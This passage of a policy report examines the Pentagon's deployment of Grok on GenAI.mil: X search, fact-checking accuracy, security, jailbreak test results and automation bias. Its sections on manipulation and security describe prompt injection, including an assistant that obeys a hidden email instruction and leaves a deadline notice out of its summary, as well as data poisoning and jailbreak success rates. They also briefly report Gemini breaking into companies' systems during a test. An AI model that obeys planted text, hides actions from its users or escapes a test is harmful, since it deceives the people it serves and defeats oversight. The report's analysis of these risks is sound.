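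This arrangement would keep analysts' questions hidden from X, but the model could search only what someone had decided to copy, so it could not open a thread outside the collection or look up an unfamiliar account. Each step would also add a delay, which might be seconds if text streams continuously or hours if staff review files and transfer them in batches.

Old copies may also lack corrections. In June 2025, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport spread on X before a Community Note, a correction written and rated by X users, appeared under it. A classified copy made in between would have contained the video's false caption without the note, and the model would not have had access to the note until the next transfer.

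The closest feature on GenAI.mil to live posts from X is the "Offline Search capability" in the military version of ChatGPT. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that the feature gives detailed citations and that updates can add new information. But it runs on the unclassified network, and OpenAI has not said that it contains social media posts.

### The case for using public posts

People often post about an event before any official reports it. The US Geological Survey tested this with earthquakes in a five-month trial, published in 2011. Its software scanned Twitter, as X was then called, for sudden increases in posts containing the word "earthquake". It detected 48 earthquakes worldwide with only two false alarms, and about three quarters of the detections came within two minutes of the earthquake. In regions with few seismographs, that was considerably faster than the instruments.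 The method missed most of the thousands of earthquakes in the agency's catalog, but it detected many that were widely felt.

Military analysts have similar reasons to watch X, since witnesses may post about explosions, troop movements or closed roads before a formal report arrives. Grok could make these posts easier to find and understand for staff who don't know X's search commands or the local language.

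But the earthquake software only counted posts, so it did not depend on any particular one being true. A chatbot that reads 40 posts and writes a paragraph has to determine which of them are true. Counting may still help with that. Indicator, a publication about online deception, suggests that when many replies ask Grok whether a post is true, it is a good sign that the post contains either viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim, whatever Grok answers.

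### How well Grok has judged posts

Since March 2025, any X user has been able to tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. *@Grok Is This True?*, a paper by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, draws on more than 1.5 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI service with an account on X, from February to September 2025. The researchers also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok 3, the version then in use, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time.

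Grok therefore did almost as well by this measure as another professional would have. But the experts disagreed with each other on about two posts in five, so the comparison can't show that Grok was usually right.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied a later sample of 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the analyzed posts and judged 51.4 percent of them true. Wack and Warren also had a Perplexity model check some of Grok's verdicts. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. The disagreements don't prove that Grok was wrong, and the two systems may also make some of the same mistakes because both draw on the web.

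Two other findings are more worrying for intelligence work. Analysts need to know where a claim came from, but only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, and most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches. Analysts also sometimes need to be told that the answer isn't known yet. Grok declined to give a verdict on only 2.1 percent of the posts it answered about, although it gave a mixed verdict on another 20 percent.

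Researchers have found more serious problems during wars. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from DFRLab, which investigates online disinformation, examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts about the conflict from 12 to 15 June 2025. It looked closely at the fake airport video, which had more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about the video 353 times and received 312 answers. Before the Community Note appeared, 31 percent of the answers accepted that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. That rate applies only to answers about this video.

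Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. It also placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and reported words that were not in the video. An officer who asked once could not have known that a colleague was getting the opposite answer.

Live information caused some of the errors. When users asked about another fake video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited reports of Iranian strikes from CBS News, CNN and Newsweek and concluded that the footage appeared to be real. The reports were accurate but did not concern that video. Grok was more careful about a rumor that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent. In more than 170 answers, it consistently said that it could not verify the claim.

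There are similar reports from other conflicts. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) described people who turned to chatbots during that year's four-day conflict between India and Pakistan and found more falsehoods. After the US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Factnameh, in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, found that Grok got the time and place of footage wrong and gave inconsistent answers in Persian and English. Factnameh checks claims about Iran, so it had reason to focus on failures, and its examples do not provide an error rate. The examples suggest that the problem persisted after xAI replaced the model used in June 2025.

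Better evidence would help. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave chatbots summaries of relevant articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The best setup scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. The researchers concluded that lack of the right information limits these models more than weak reasoning does. But in the first hour of an attack, there are no fact-checking articles for the model to read.

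Community Notes fill only a small part of this gap. Grok began citing the note on the airport video within about a minute of the note appearing, and it usually rejected the video after that. But Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only 3.3 percent of the posts that users had questioned. When contributors did write a note, the median note came half an hour after the first request to Grok. *Asking Grok* (2026) also found little overlap between the posts people ask Grok about and those with notes.

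### Manipulation through posts

An enemy could mislead a chatbot that reads X just by posting on X, without breaking into a military network. Coordinated accounts would make the deception more convincing. If 20 accounts describe the same invented explosion in different words, a search by meaning may return all of them, and the model may treat them as 20 independent reports. Sorting by latest favors whoever posts most often, and sorting by "Top" may favor posts with many likes and replies, which fake accounts can supply.

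Grok can also misidentify accounts that look official. DFRLab found that Grok said in one answer that an account named Daily Iran Military was the official account of Iran's military, and in another that it was not. The account had a blue check mark, which X once gave to users whose identity it had verified but now includes in a paid subscription.

A post can also contain instructions aimed at the model, such as an order to ignore other reports, which is a form of prompt injection. Restricting searches to trusted accounts reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the restriction does not apply when Grok opens a thread, according to xAI's guide. A stranger could therefore reply to the port authority's post, and the reply could end up in the officer's prompt.

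Musk's control of both X and Grok creates a different risk. X decides how its search ranks posts, and a change made for ordinary commercial reasons could alter what military staff read. The Pentagon would struggle to notice, because staff would not see the posts dropped from the results. There is no public evidence that Musk has changed X's ranking to influence the military.

In July 2025 Simon Willison, a software developer, showed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for posts by its owner, Elon Musk, before answering a controversial question. When asked about Israel and Gaza, it searched Musk's account for posts that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. xAI said the following week that it had changed Grok's instructions to stop this. An officer's question about which side was responsible for an attack might have triggered such a search, though a question about a port probably would not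 have.

These weaknesses matter less to trained analysts, who can treat a post as a tip and check it against satellite images or other reports. But the Pentagon promised the feature to all three million people on GenAI.mil, and most of them do not verify sources as part of their jobs.

### Whether the August version has the feature

When Grok opened on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, the Department of War's announcement did not mention X, live search or real-time information. It gave market research and supply chain management as example uses. The Pentagon's news story by Lopez repeats the announcement's list of features, and neither Vincent nor Jamison (2026), in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, reports a connection to X.

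SpaceXSI, as Musk's AI business is now called, still advertises real-time searches of "the web, X, and news sources" to government customers on its website. The company does not say whether GenAI.mil has this feature or which networks support it.

In a sworn statement in June 2026, Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, told a federal court that the government version of Grok "offers features unique to xAI", according to The Debrief. Those features could well include access to X, but The Debrief does not name them. Stanley was also describing a model already used in systems such as Maven, more than two months before Grok reached GenAI.mil.

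The Pentagon had presented information from X as a decisive advantage in December, so it probably would have mentioned the feature in August if the feature had been ready. Grok most likely opened on GenAI.mil without it, but neither the Pentagon nor the company has confirmed this.

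## Security and over-reliance: the case against Grok on classified networks

Hegseth had not promised Grok itself for classified networks, but Defense One noted that the January memo described GenAI.mil as offering models including Grok and Gemini at IL5 "and above". Reports of a classified deal followed in February. In the week of the speech, Public Citizen's *Grok's Record of Sexual Exploitation and Ongoing International Investigations Should Disqualify It* argued that the deepfake scandal ruled Grok out for federal or classified work. Other objections concerned what happens to secrets inside a commercial model, how outsiders might manipulate it, how well xAI had tested it, and whether staff would notice its mistakes.

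### Warnings from inside the government

The most specific warnings came from federal officials, most of them anonymous. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026), published on 27 February, traced them back to the Biden administration, when the CDAO declined to use Grok. Officials there struggled to determine what data xAI had trained the model on. They also thought its safeguards were weak and that xAI had done too little red teaming. In November 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA) conducted a classified review of several language models and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others such as Claude. Some parts of the Pentagon avoided Grok as a result.

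The doubts continued under President Trump. GSA officials wrote that Grok's failures went beyond unusual cases and showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning those without extra filters. The warnings reached Ed Forst, the head of GSA, according to Futurism. GSA put xAI's logo on USAi, a site where federal employees can try out AI models, but kept Grok off it, largely because of safety concerns.

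Matthew Johnson's responsible AI team at the Pentagon sent memos up the chain of command questioning whether Grok met government ethics standards. Johnson resigned in mid-February, partly because he believed safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. When the newspaper asked him about it, he pointed to a farewell post praising his team.

These accounts agree, but outsiders can check very little of them. The NSA's review is secret, and it predates Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, so xAI may have fixed some of what the reviewers found. In the remarks the newspaper quoted, neither the GSA nor the Pentagon addressed a specific finding. A GSA official said the agency had evaluated Grok rigorously and was keeping it on schedule. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called xAI a "national champion" and said he looked forward to putting Grok on GenAI.mil.

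The Energy Department provides a better documented case of use before testing was complete. In February, Branch pointed out that the department was piloting Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons safety. The department's inventory still listed pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment as in progress.

### What a sealed copy can protect

Running a sealed copy of Grok on a classified network, with no connection to the public internet, would fully resolve some of the security objections but would not address others.

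Branch complained that Grok's "training, tuning, and safeguards remain opaque". Most of a model's behavior comes from its weights, which number in the billions or more and can't be read like ordinary program code to learn what the model will do. But researchers who have the weights can study the model's internal activity as it answers and search more systematically for phrases that change its behavior. Suppliers of closed models keep the weights secret, so outside researchers can only send questions and read the replies.

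xAI can change Grok's standing instructions overnight on the public service, but a copy on an isolated network stays the same until someone carries in an update, so testers can examine the same version that staff use. The Pentagon still cannot tell from the copy what data the model was trained on, and the copy includes any hidden faults the model already had.

This objection applies to Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude too, because their makers also keep the weights secret. According to the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf made the general argument in July 2025, telling DefenseScoop that commercial models pose a far greater safety and security threat than models built for the military. The CDAO's earlier difficulty in tracing training data is an objection more specific to Grok.

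The simplest leak occurs when someone types a secret into a service that stores conversations on the supplier's computers. Using a copy of the model isolated from the supplier prevents this, but secrets can still reach the wrong people inside the government, where staff are allowed to see only the material they need for their work.

German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, explains how this could happen. If a company trains a model on secret reports, the facts in them become part of the model's weights, which have no clearance levels. An analyst who works on Iraq could then ask the model for the names of American informants in Asia. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI data company, said compartmentalization "goes out the window".

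Retrieval is safer. The Iraq analyst's assistant searches a library that holds only documents she may read, and a commercial model on a secure server writes the answer from the results. Such systems often delete the exchange when the session ends, so the model retains nothing. The secrets stay separate as long as the library's permissions are correct.

The Pentagon was reportedly also planning to have companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* cites a warning from Aalok Mehta, who formerly led policy work at Google and OpenAI, that a model shared across the department could reveal classified information to personnel without the right clearance. He did not expect the information to become public.

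Staff can also cause a leak without entering anything secret, because many harmless details may reveal an operation when combined. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* argues that GenAI.mil encourages people to put more of their routine work in one place. As evidence of how careless people can be, it cites military enthusiasts who have repeatedly posted restricted material on the forums of the video game War Thunder to win arguments about weapons.

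**Prompt injection.** A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it has to learn to tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by hiding an instruction in the material. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing message in the inbox contains an instruction to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant obeys, and the summary looks normal to the user.

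Former military officials told Marine Corps Times that attackers might soon instruct chatbots to copy files or spread lies. A model on a sealed network cannot send files to an attacker outside. But intelligence agencies deliberately bring foreign documents and messages onto classified networks, and a hostile government could plant instructions in text it expects the Americans to collect. Those instructions might make the model omit a warning from a summary, which requires no outside connection. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* also describes attacks that poison a shared database, so that an injected instruction affects later sessions and other applications.

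**Poisoned data and the supply chain.** Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is being trained. An attacker plants false or manipulated text where a company will gather training data, so that the model absorbs a false claim or learns to misbehave when it sees a particular phrase. People who had reviewed Grok for the government told The Wall Street Journal that recent tests showed it to be more susceptible to poisoning than other models, but they gave no figures. Branch notes that xAI trained Grok on data from X's users, and anyone can post on X. Running a sealed copy of the model does not protect against poisoning already in its weights, and each update could introduce more.

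The isolated network also ends xAI's remote access, but someone still has to install and repair the model. Under the reported training plan, supplier employees with clearances could see classified data in rare cases. Vetting those employees does not establish whether the model itself is trustworthy. Warren contrasted the Pentagon's strict vetting of people and contractors with the lack of public information about what assurances xAI had given on security and data handling.

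### Tests of Grok and Gemini

Public tests measure a model's resistance to prompt injection and jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user, rather than a third party, gets the model to break its rules, for instance by presenting a request for a bomb design as part of a story.

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) tested prompt injection with prepared attack templates and 12 variations. Dziemian and colleagues instead ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, without knowing which model they were attacking. To succeed, they usually had to make the model take a harmful action and hide it from the user.

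In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested jailbreaks for FAR.AI, an AI safety research group (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They combined 67 known techniques, first at random and then guided by an experienced attacker. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of 72 harmful requests in any one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

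| Test | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection with templates, October 2025 (*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*) | xAI's models the most vulnerable of any supplier's | Almost no successful attacks |
| Prompt injection by human attackers, published March 2026 (Dziemian and colleagues) | Grok 4 in the sturdier group, with the Claude and GPT models | Gemini 2.5 Pro the weakest of 13, with 8.5% of attempts succeeding |
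| Random jailbreaks, July 2026 (Timm and colleagues) | Grok 4.5: 63 of 1,000 universal | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 18 of 1,000 universal |
| Expert-guided jailbreaks, July 2026 (Timm and colleagues) | Grok 4.5: 385 of 500 universal | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 231 of 500 universal |
| Average cost of finding one universal jailbreak at random, July 2026 (Timm and colleagues) | About $58 | About $278 |

Grok did worse than Gemini in one of the two injection tests and better in the other. The tests used different attacks and may not have tested the same versions of the models, so they are not good evidence that Grok is generally worse at resisting hidden instructions. Gemini also improved quickly. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent worked on Gemini 3 Pro.

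But newer or more capable models were not consistently safer against injection attacks in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October. The attacks succeeded 19.6 percent of the time on average. The highest rate the paper highlights is 41.9 percent, for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

The jailbreak results are clearer, and they support the GSA team's worry about compliance. Grok 4.5 did worse than Gemini in both searches. xAI had eliminated the universal biological jailbreaks that experts found in Grok 4.3, but Grok 4.5 was no better in the other four fields. In a sample that people checked, the automated judges missed about 24 percent of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the failures, so the counts are more likely too low than too high.

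Gemini also did poorly. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a buyer who cared most about resistance to misuse would not have chosen either of the first two models on GenAI.mil's list. Google also confirmed in September 2026 that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during a test, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

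These tests concern public safeguards, and the military may want different ones. An explosives specialist with a clearance needs a model that will discuss explosives, and a refusal would slow the specialist down without protecting anyone. Still, a dishonest or careless insider could misuse a model that complies with almost any request. The test results also give some idea of how thoroughly a company tests its products before release.

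The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asks experts to grade the companies' safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published the month before the strategy, gave xAI a D, with 1.17 points out of 4, and Google DeepMind a C, with 2.08. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July 2026 xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, while Google DeepMind still had a C. The index also scores how much companies disclose, so a low grade does not by itself show that a particular model is unsafe.

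### Trusting fluent errors

Branch also objected to how staff at Livermore were using Grok. They used it to answer questions, summarize material and draft documents, and he argued that such tasks shape how analysts frame a problem and interpret evidence. If a chatbot's last 50 answers were right, a busy reader has little reason to check the next one, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Isolating the model from the internet doesn't reduce this bias, and may make checking harder because users can't search the public web from the same computer.

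*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested this tendency with simulated military decisions. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of the images from memory and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion, and the participants could change their answer.

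In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their decisions in 58 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed with them. In an online experiment with 423 people, they did so in 67 percent. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, despite a warning that the robot's advice could be wrong.

The participants were not trained soldiers, and many must have been unsure of their first answers because the images went by so quickly. Asking for a second opinion is sensible in that position, but they gave too much weight to advice that had no basis.

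*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) used a larger and more representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among people who knew more. This is a bad sign for a department that gave a chatbot to three million people with little instruction, because a short introduction may teach users just enough to make them overconfident.

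An older experiment, now mainly of historical interest, bears on how the Pentagon designs its software. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had people match targets with weapons. Faulty automation harmed their decisions more when it recommended a choice than when it only organized the information. This suggests that software that ranks targets needs more checking than software that finds relevant reports.

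None of these experiments used a modern chatbot. Current models are right far more often than Holbrook's robot, so relying on them does less harm on average. But readers who rarely see errors get little practice spotting them, and a chatbot can give a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer.

### The Minab school strike

The fear of over-reliance became more concrete after the war with Iran began on 28 February. American forces used the Maven Smart System with Claude running inside it. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the system generated and prioritized roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

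One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Press reports citing American officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

Human reviewers may not catch software errors caused by outdated intelligence. Suppose a database still lists a building as military years after its use changed. Software that ranks targets may put the building high on its list, and a reviewer who checks the list against the same database will find no discrepancy. Only a new image or a report from another source would reveal the mistake.

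A thousand targets in a day is about 42 an hour. At that rate, there could be little time for a fresh check of each target if vetting was left until that day. But many reviewers can share the work, and planners may have vetted some targets long before the war, so the figure does not show that anyone rushed the decision on the school.

How much the AI contributed remains disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). A human may well have approved the strike, but the public still does not know what that person saw or whether anyone passed on the warnings.

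The strike is not evidence about Grok, because reports name Claude as the model in Maven at the time, and news of Grok's classified deal had appeared only five days before the war began. Better safeguards against jailbreaks would not have corrected an old database entry. If over-reliance was a cause, it is a risk with any model the Pentagon uses.

### The risk of doing without

Hegseth's argument that delay is the greater danger has some force. Intelligence agencies collect far more than their analysts can read, and an unread warning is as useless as one that a chatbot leaves out. People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners relied on maps and databases that did not show the embassy's new location. Software that compared those records with newer ones might have caught the error.

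The Pentagon also had a practical reason to consider Grok in February 2026. Claude had been one of the few models approved for classified networks, and the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic that soon led to Claude's removal. Google and OpenAI were then approved only for unclassified work, according to The Wall Street Journal, while xAI had accepted the military's terms. Refusing Grok could therefore have left a gap in service until another supplier was ready. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the newspaper that he did not consider Grok and Claude "peers in performance right now" across everything the military needed.

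The case for having AI on classified networks, and for having more than one supplier, is therefore stronger than the case for using Grok in every role there. Officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. A false answer there can mislead planners, but they have much more time to question it than officers choosing targets at the pace of the Iran campaign.

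## The "AI peacocking" criticism and reactions in Russia, China and allied countries

In an essay published on 21 January 2026, nine days after the Starbase speech, Zena Assaad called the strategy "AI peacocking". By this she meant showing off AI to look powerful when the systems are too unreliable to justify the display. Assaad, an engineer at the Australian National University, studies the safety of human-machine teams and has held a fellowship at the Australian Army's research center. Her essay appeared in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public.

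Assaad argues that the strategy is meant to signal American leadership and that AI can't reliably do what Hegseth promised. Either claim could be true without the other, and events in 2026 supported the first more than the second.

### The strategy as a signal

Hegseth clearly wanted to impress people. The Department of War memo is headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The launch statement, quoted in Bernama's *Pentagon Announces Launch Of AI Development Strategy For Defence Sector* (2026), promised to make the United States "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". He also announced Grok more than seven months before staff could use it.

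The day before Assaad's essay appeared, Annett and Giordano described signaling as a normal part of the policy, writing for the National Defense University that AI leadership serves as "an internal force multiplier and an external signaling mechanism". The memo fits that description better than it fits pure display. It sets deadlines for data catalogs and hiring plans, which would be unnecessary if Hegseth only wanted to impress foreign governments, and it has a classified annex that those governments aren't allowed to read.

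Signaling can also help deter rivals. A state has to show some of its strength to convince a rival that an attack would fail or bring unacceptable losses. Emil Michael argued along these lines at a Breitbart event in Washington in August. He hoped the military could use AI to win battles before they began, according to *В Пентагоне уверены, что с помощью ИИ США сможет выиграть битвы* (Aleshin, 2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. SecureWorld (2026), a cybersecurity news site, noted that the Pentagon presents its fast rollout of AI as both an advantage over China and a way to save time.

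A signal deters only if the rival believes it. Biologists often explain the peacock's tail as an honest signal, because a weak bird could not grow and carry one. A press release takes almost no effort, so Russia or China can discount it. Software that works in a real war is much harder to fake. Even then, deterrence is difficult to prove, since a rival that doesn't attack may never have planned to.

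### Whether the systems work

GenAI.mil had been open for only six weeks when Assaad wrote. More than 1.3 million people had used it by early May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026), and SecureWorld put the figure at 1.7 million by September. A Pentagon official told the Examiner that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used AI to write operations orders for the Latin America region in about six weeks, a job that usually takes nine to 12 months. In August, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argued that GenAI.mil had challenged the usual view that the Pentagon is slow to adopt commercial technology.

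The models also improved greatly during the year, so a general claim that they are too unreliable for military staff work is out of date. However, the official compared only the time spent on the orders and did not report whether commanders found them better or worse than usual.

Evidence from combat also goes against the idea that the Pentagon's display was empty. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). He may overrate a tool his own command adopted, but he is in a position to know how many aircraft came back. He said necessity had pushed his service to apply tools that were already available, so his example is weak evidence for the January strategy in particular.

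The campaign's speed is weaker evidence of reliability. Striking 1,000 targets in a day shows that software can help produce a long target list quickly, but it doesn't show that the list is correct. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) credited AI with part of that speed and argued that war still needs human judgment. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Hegseth had told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions.

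The critics at the September hearing were reacting to AI's use in war, not to the January memo, and their worry is almost the reverse of Assaad's. They described the danger of software that is good enough for officers to use at great speed but still sometimes wrong. A system that produced few usable targets would not outpace its human reviewers.

In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, John Arquilla (2026) argued that strategic air power had failed against Iran even with AI's help. If he is right, Hegseth's promise of dominance was too grand, but the software may still have worked well, because bombing can hit the targets planners choose without making an enemy give in.

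Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Washington Examiner in May that "it's long overdue that the Pentagon has access to these systems." She was talking about new agreements for classified networks, not answering Assaad. Her point counts against the view that the models were not worth having, but it doesn't answer the charge of showing off, since the Pentagon could be late to adopt the models and still boast about them.

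Assaad's technical objection still holds in a narrower form, since a model that drafts orders well may be unsafe for choosing targets. Kane and Chaudhry ask whether the Pentagon "can evaluate what it deploys before it deploys it". They expect adoption to stay within a few enthusiastic offices unless the department builds up its policy, workforce and infrastructure. *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that a military that expects too much of AI grows overconfident, while one that expects too little may give an advantage to an opponent that adapts faster.

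### Cost and an arms race

Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, wrote the Inkstick article that faulted Hegseth for measuring success by adoption. It also said the strategy's haste "raises serious questions" about price and an arms race. In a revised version published in The Nation on 7 April, *The Pentagon Is Going "AI First"*, Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026) went further and said that haste would "almost certainly" produce flawed weapons, exorbitant prices and a faster arms race. The war with Iran had begun between the two versions, but the second added no new evidence about prices.

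On cost, they argue that Hegseth is removing checks on shoddy work and overcharging while making the military more dependent on private suppliers. They point to the Army's ten-year, $5.6 billion contract with the software company Salesforce, which is seven times the combined ceiling of the four AI contracts of July 2025. But the size of a contract isn't evidence that the Army overpaid. Judging that would require a rival's price or the cost of the systems that Salesforce is to replace. The Salesforce deal is also mainly for combining scattered data, not buying frontier models.

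The low introductory prices for chatbots, such as Grok's 42 cents, fit the worry about dependence well. Hegseth's order on replaceable parts should limit that dependence if program managers enforce it. Neither side can show it is right without a published budget for the strategy.

*The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, gave a larger sum, tens of billions of dollars, for the Pentagon's spending on adopting new technologies, not for Hegseth's seven projects. It warned that military AI without oversight could endanger lives and civil liberties.

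Abou-Elias and Hartung also place the strategy in a long history of military technology falling short of expectations. In the Vietnam era, General William Westmoreland believed that electronic sensors would transform the battlefield, but the Viet Cong found fairly simple ways around them. After the 1991 Gulf War, government auditors tested the claim that one laser-guided bomb was enough to destroy a target. They found that destroying a target had taken, on average, 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions.

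The Gulf War audit is the more useful precedent because it compared a sales claim with results. It did not show that guided bombs were useless, and the United States relied on them in Iraq and Afghanistan. Abou-Elias and Hartung reply that those wars failed anyway, and Arquilla makes much the same point about Iran.

In September, the Pentagon rejected calls from industry experts and members of Congress to slow down in the AI arms race, arguing that a pause would let America's adversaries gain ground, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026). An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* gave a reason for such urgency, arguing that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whichever military deploys them faster and connects them better to its data and command systems.

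Both sides can point to China's display of autonomous drones in a military parade. The Washington Examiner cited a New York Times report that the drones "set off alarm bells" at the Pentagon, which concluded that it was behind. Hegseth therefore did not start the race, but the Chinese display seems to have alarmed American officials more than it deterred them, and an American display could have the same effect in Beijing.

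### Russia: official statements and commentary

President Vladimir Putin had set out Russia's official line on AI before Hegseth signed the memo. In November 2025 he said that having a complete range of Russian AI technologies was a matter of national, technological and "value" sovereignty, and in December he spoke of the need to use AI and robotics to develop the armed forces. *Pentagon announces new AI acceleration strategy* (2026), published by the Russian state broadcaster RT on 13 January, ended with these remarks but quoted no Russian official's response to the strategy itself.

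Russian state media treated the launch as ordinary foreign news. RT summarized Hegseth's plans without criticism and repeated the Pentagon's loose claim that Trump had mandated them. Sputnik and RIA Novosti were similarly neutral in a wire report that Malaysia's national news agency, Bernama, carried from Moscow.

The tone had changed little by August, when Vesti reported Michael's remarks on deterrence. Sputnik's *五角大楼：AI或助美军实现"未战先胜"* (2026) reported the same remarks for Chinese readers and described the January strategy as a plan to use more AI in combat, intelligence and administration, mainly to support decisions and command. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so the article is not evidence of a Chinese reaction.

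Commentators said more, mostly about later events. The nearest Russian equivalent to the peacocking charge is *Пит кипит* ("Pete Is Seething"), an article in the newspaper Izvestia (Kuzmak, 2026). It suggested that Hegseth's loud announcements of new technology projects could turn out to be his swan song. Kuzmak wrote it in October, nine months after the AI memo, about Hegseth's plans for the wars of the future.

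Others borrowed from the American press. *Пентагон в сетях ИИ* (Ovchinsky, 2026), a July post on the newspaper Zavtra's website, retold reports about the Pentagon's recruitment of young engineers and its plan for AI agents that offer commanders targets within seconds. In September the news agency APN paired Hegseth's prediction that future wars would depend on AI and autonomy with Defense News's warning that people may have too little time to make a meaningful choice (АПН, 2026, *Глава Пентагона заявил, что военные действия грядущего будут опираться "на ИИ*). The Pentagon's message therefore reached Russian readers along with American doubts about it, but these articles are poor evidence of how Russia's own military rates the systems.

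Russia would struggle to match them in any case. According to *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, Russian industry hopes to make 28-nanometer chips by 2030, a technology from 2011, while the leading AI countries use 3-nanometer chips. For now, the Kremlin depends on smuggled hardware. The foundation sees a mismatch between Putin's demand for "sovereign" AI and what Russia can build, similar to the one Assaad accused Hegseth of.

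### China: private talks and public refusals

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that some Chinese officials had privately discussed arms control for AI, though nobody knew how it might work. Evan Medeiros, a Georgetown professor who once worked at the National Security Council, told the newspaper that they saw "a gap in capability that may play to our strengths". American experts estimated that China was perhaps six months or less behind in the most advanced models, but probably years behind in making the chips.

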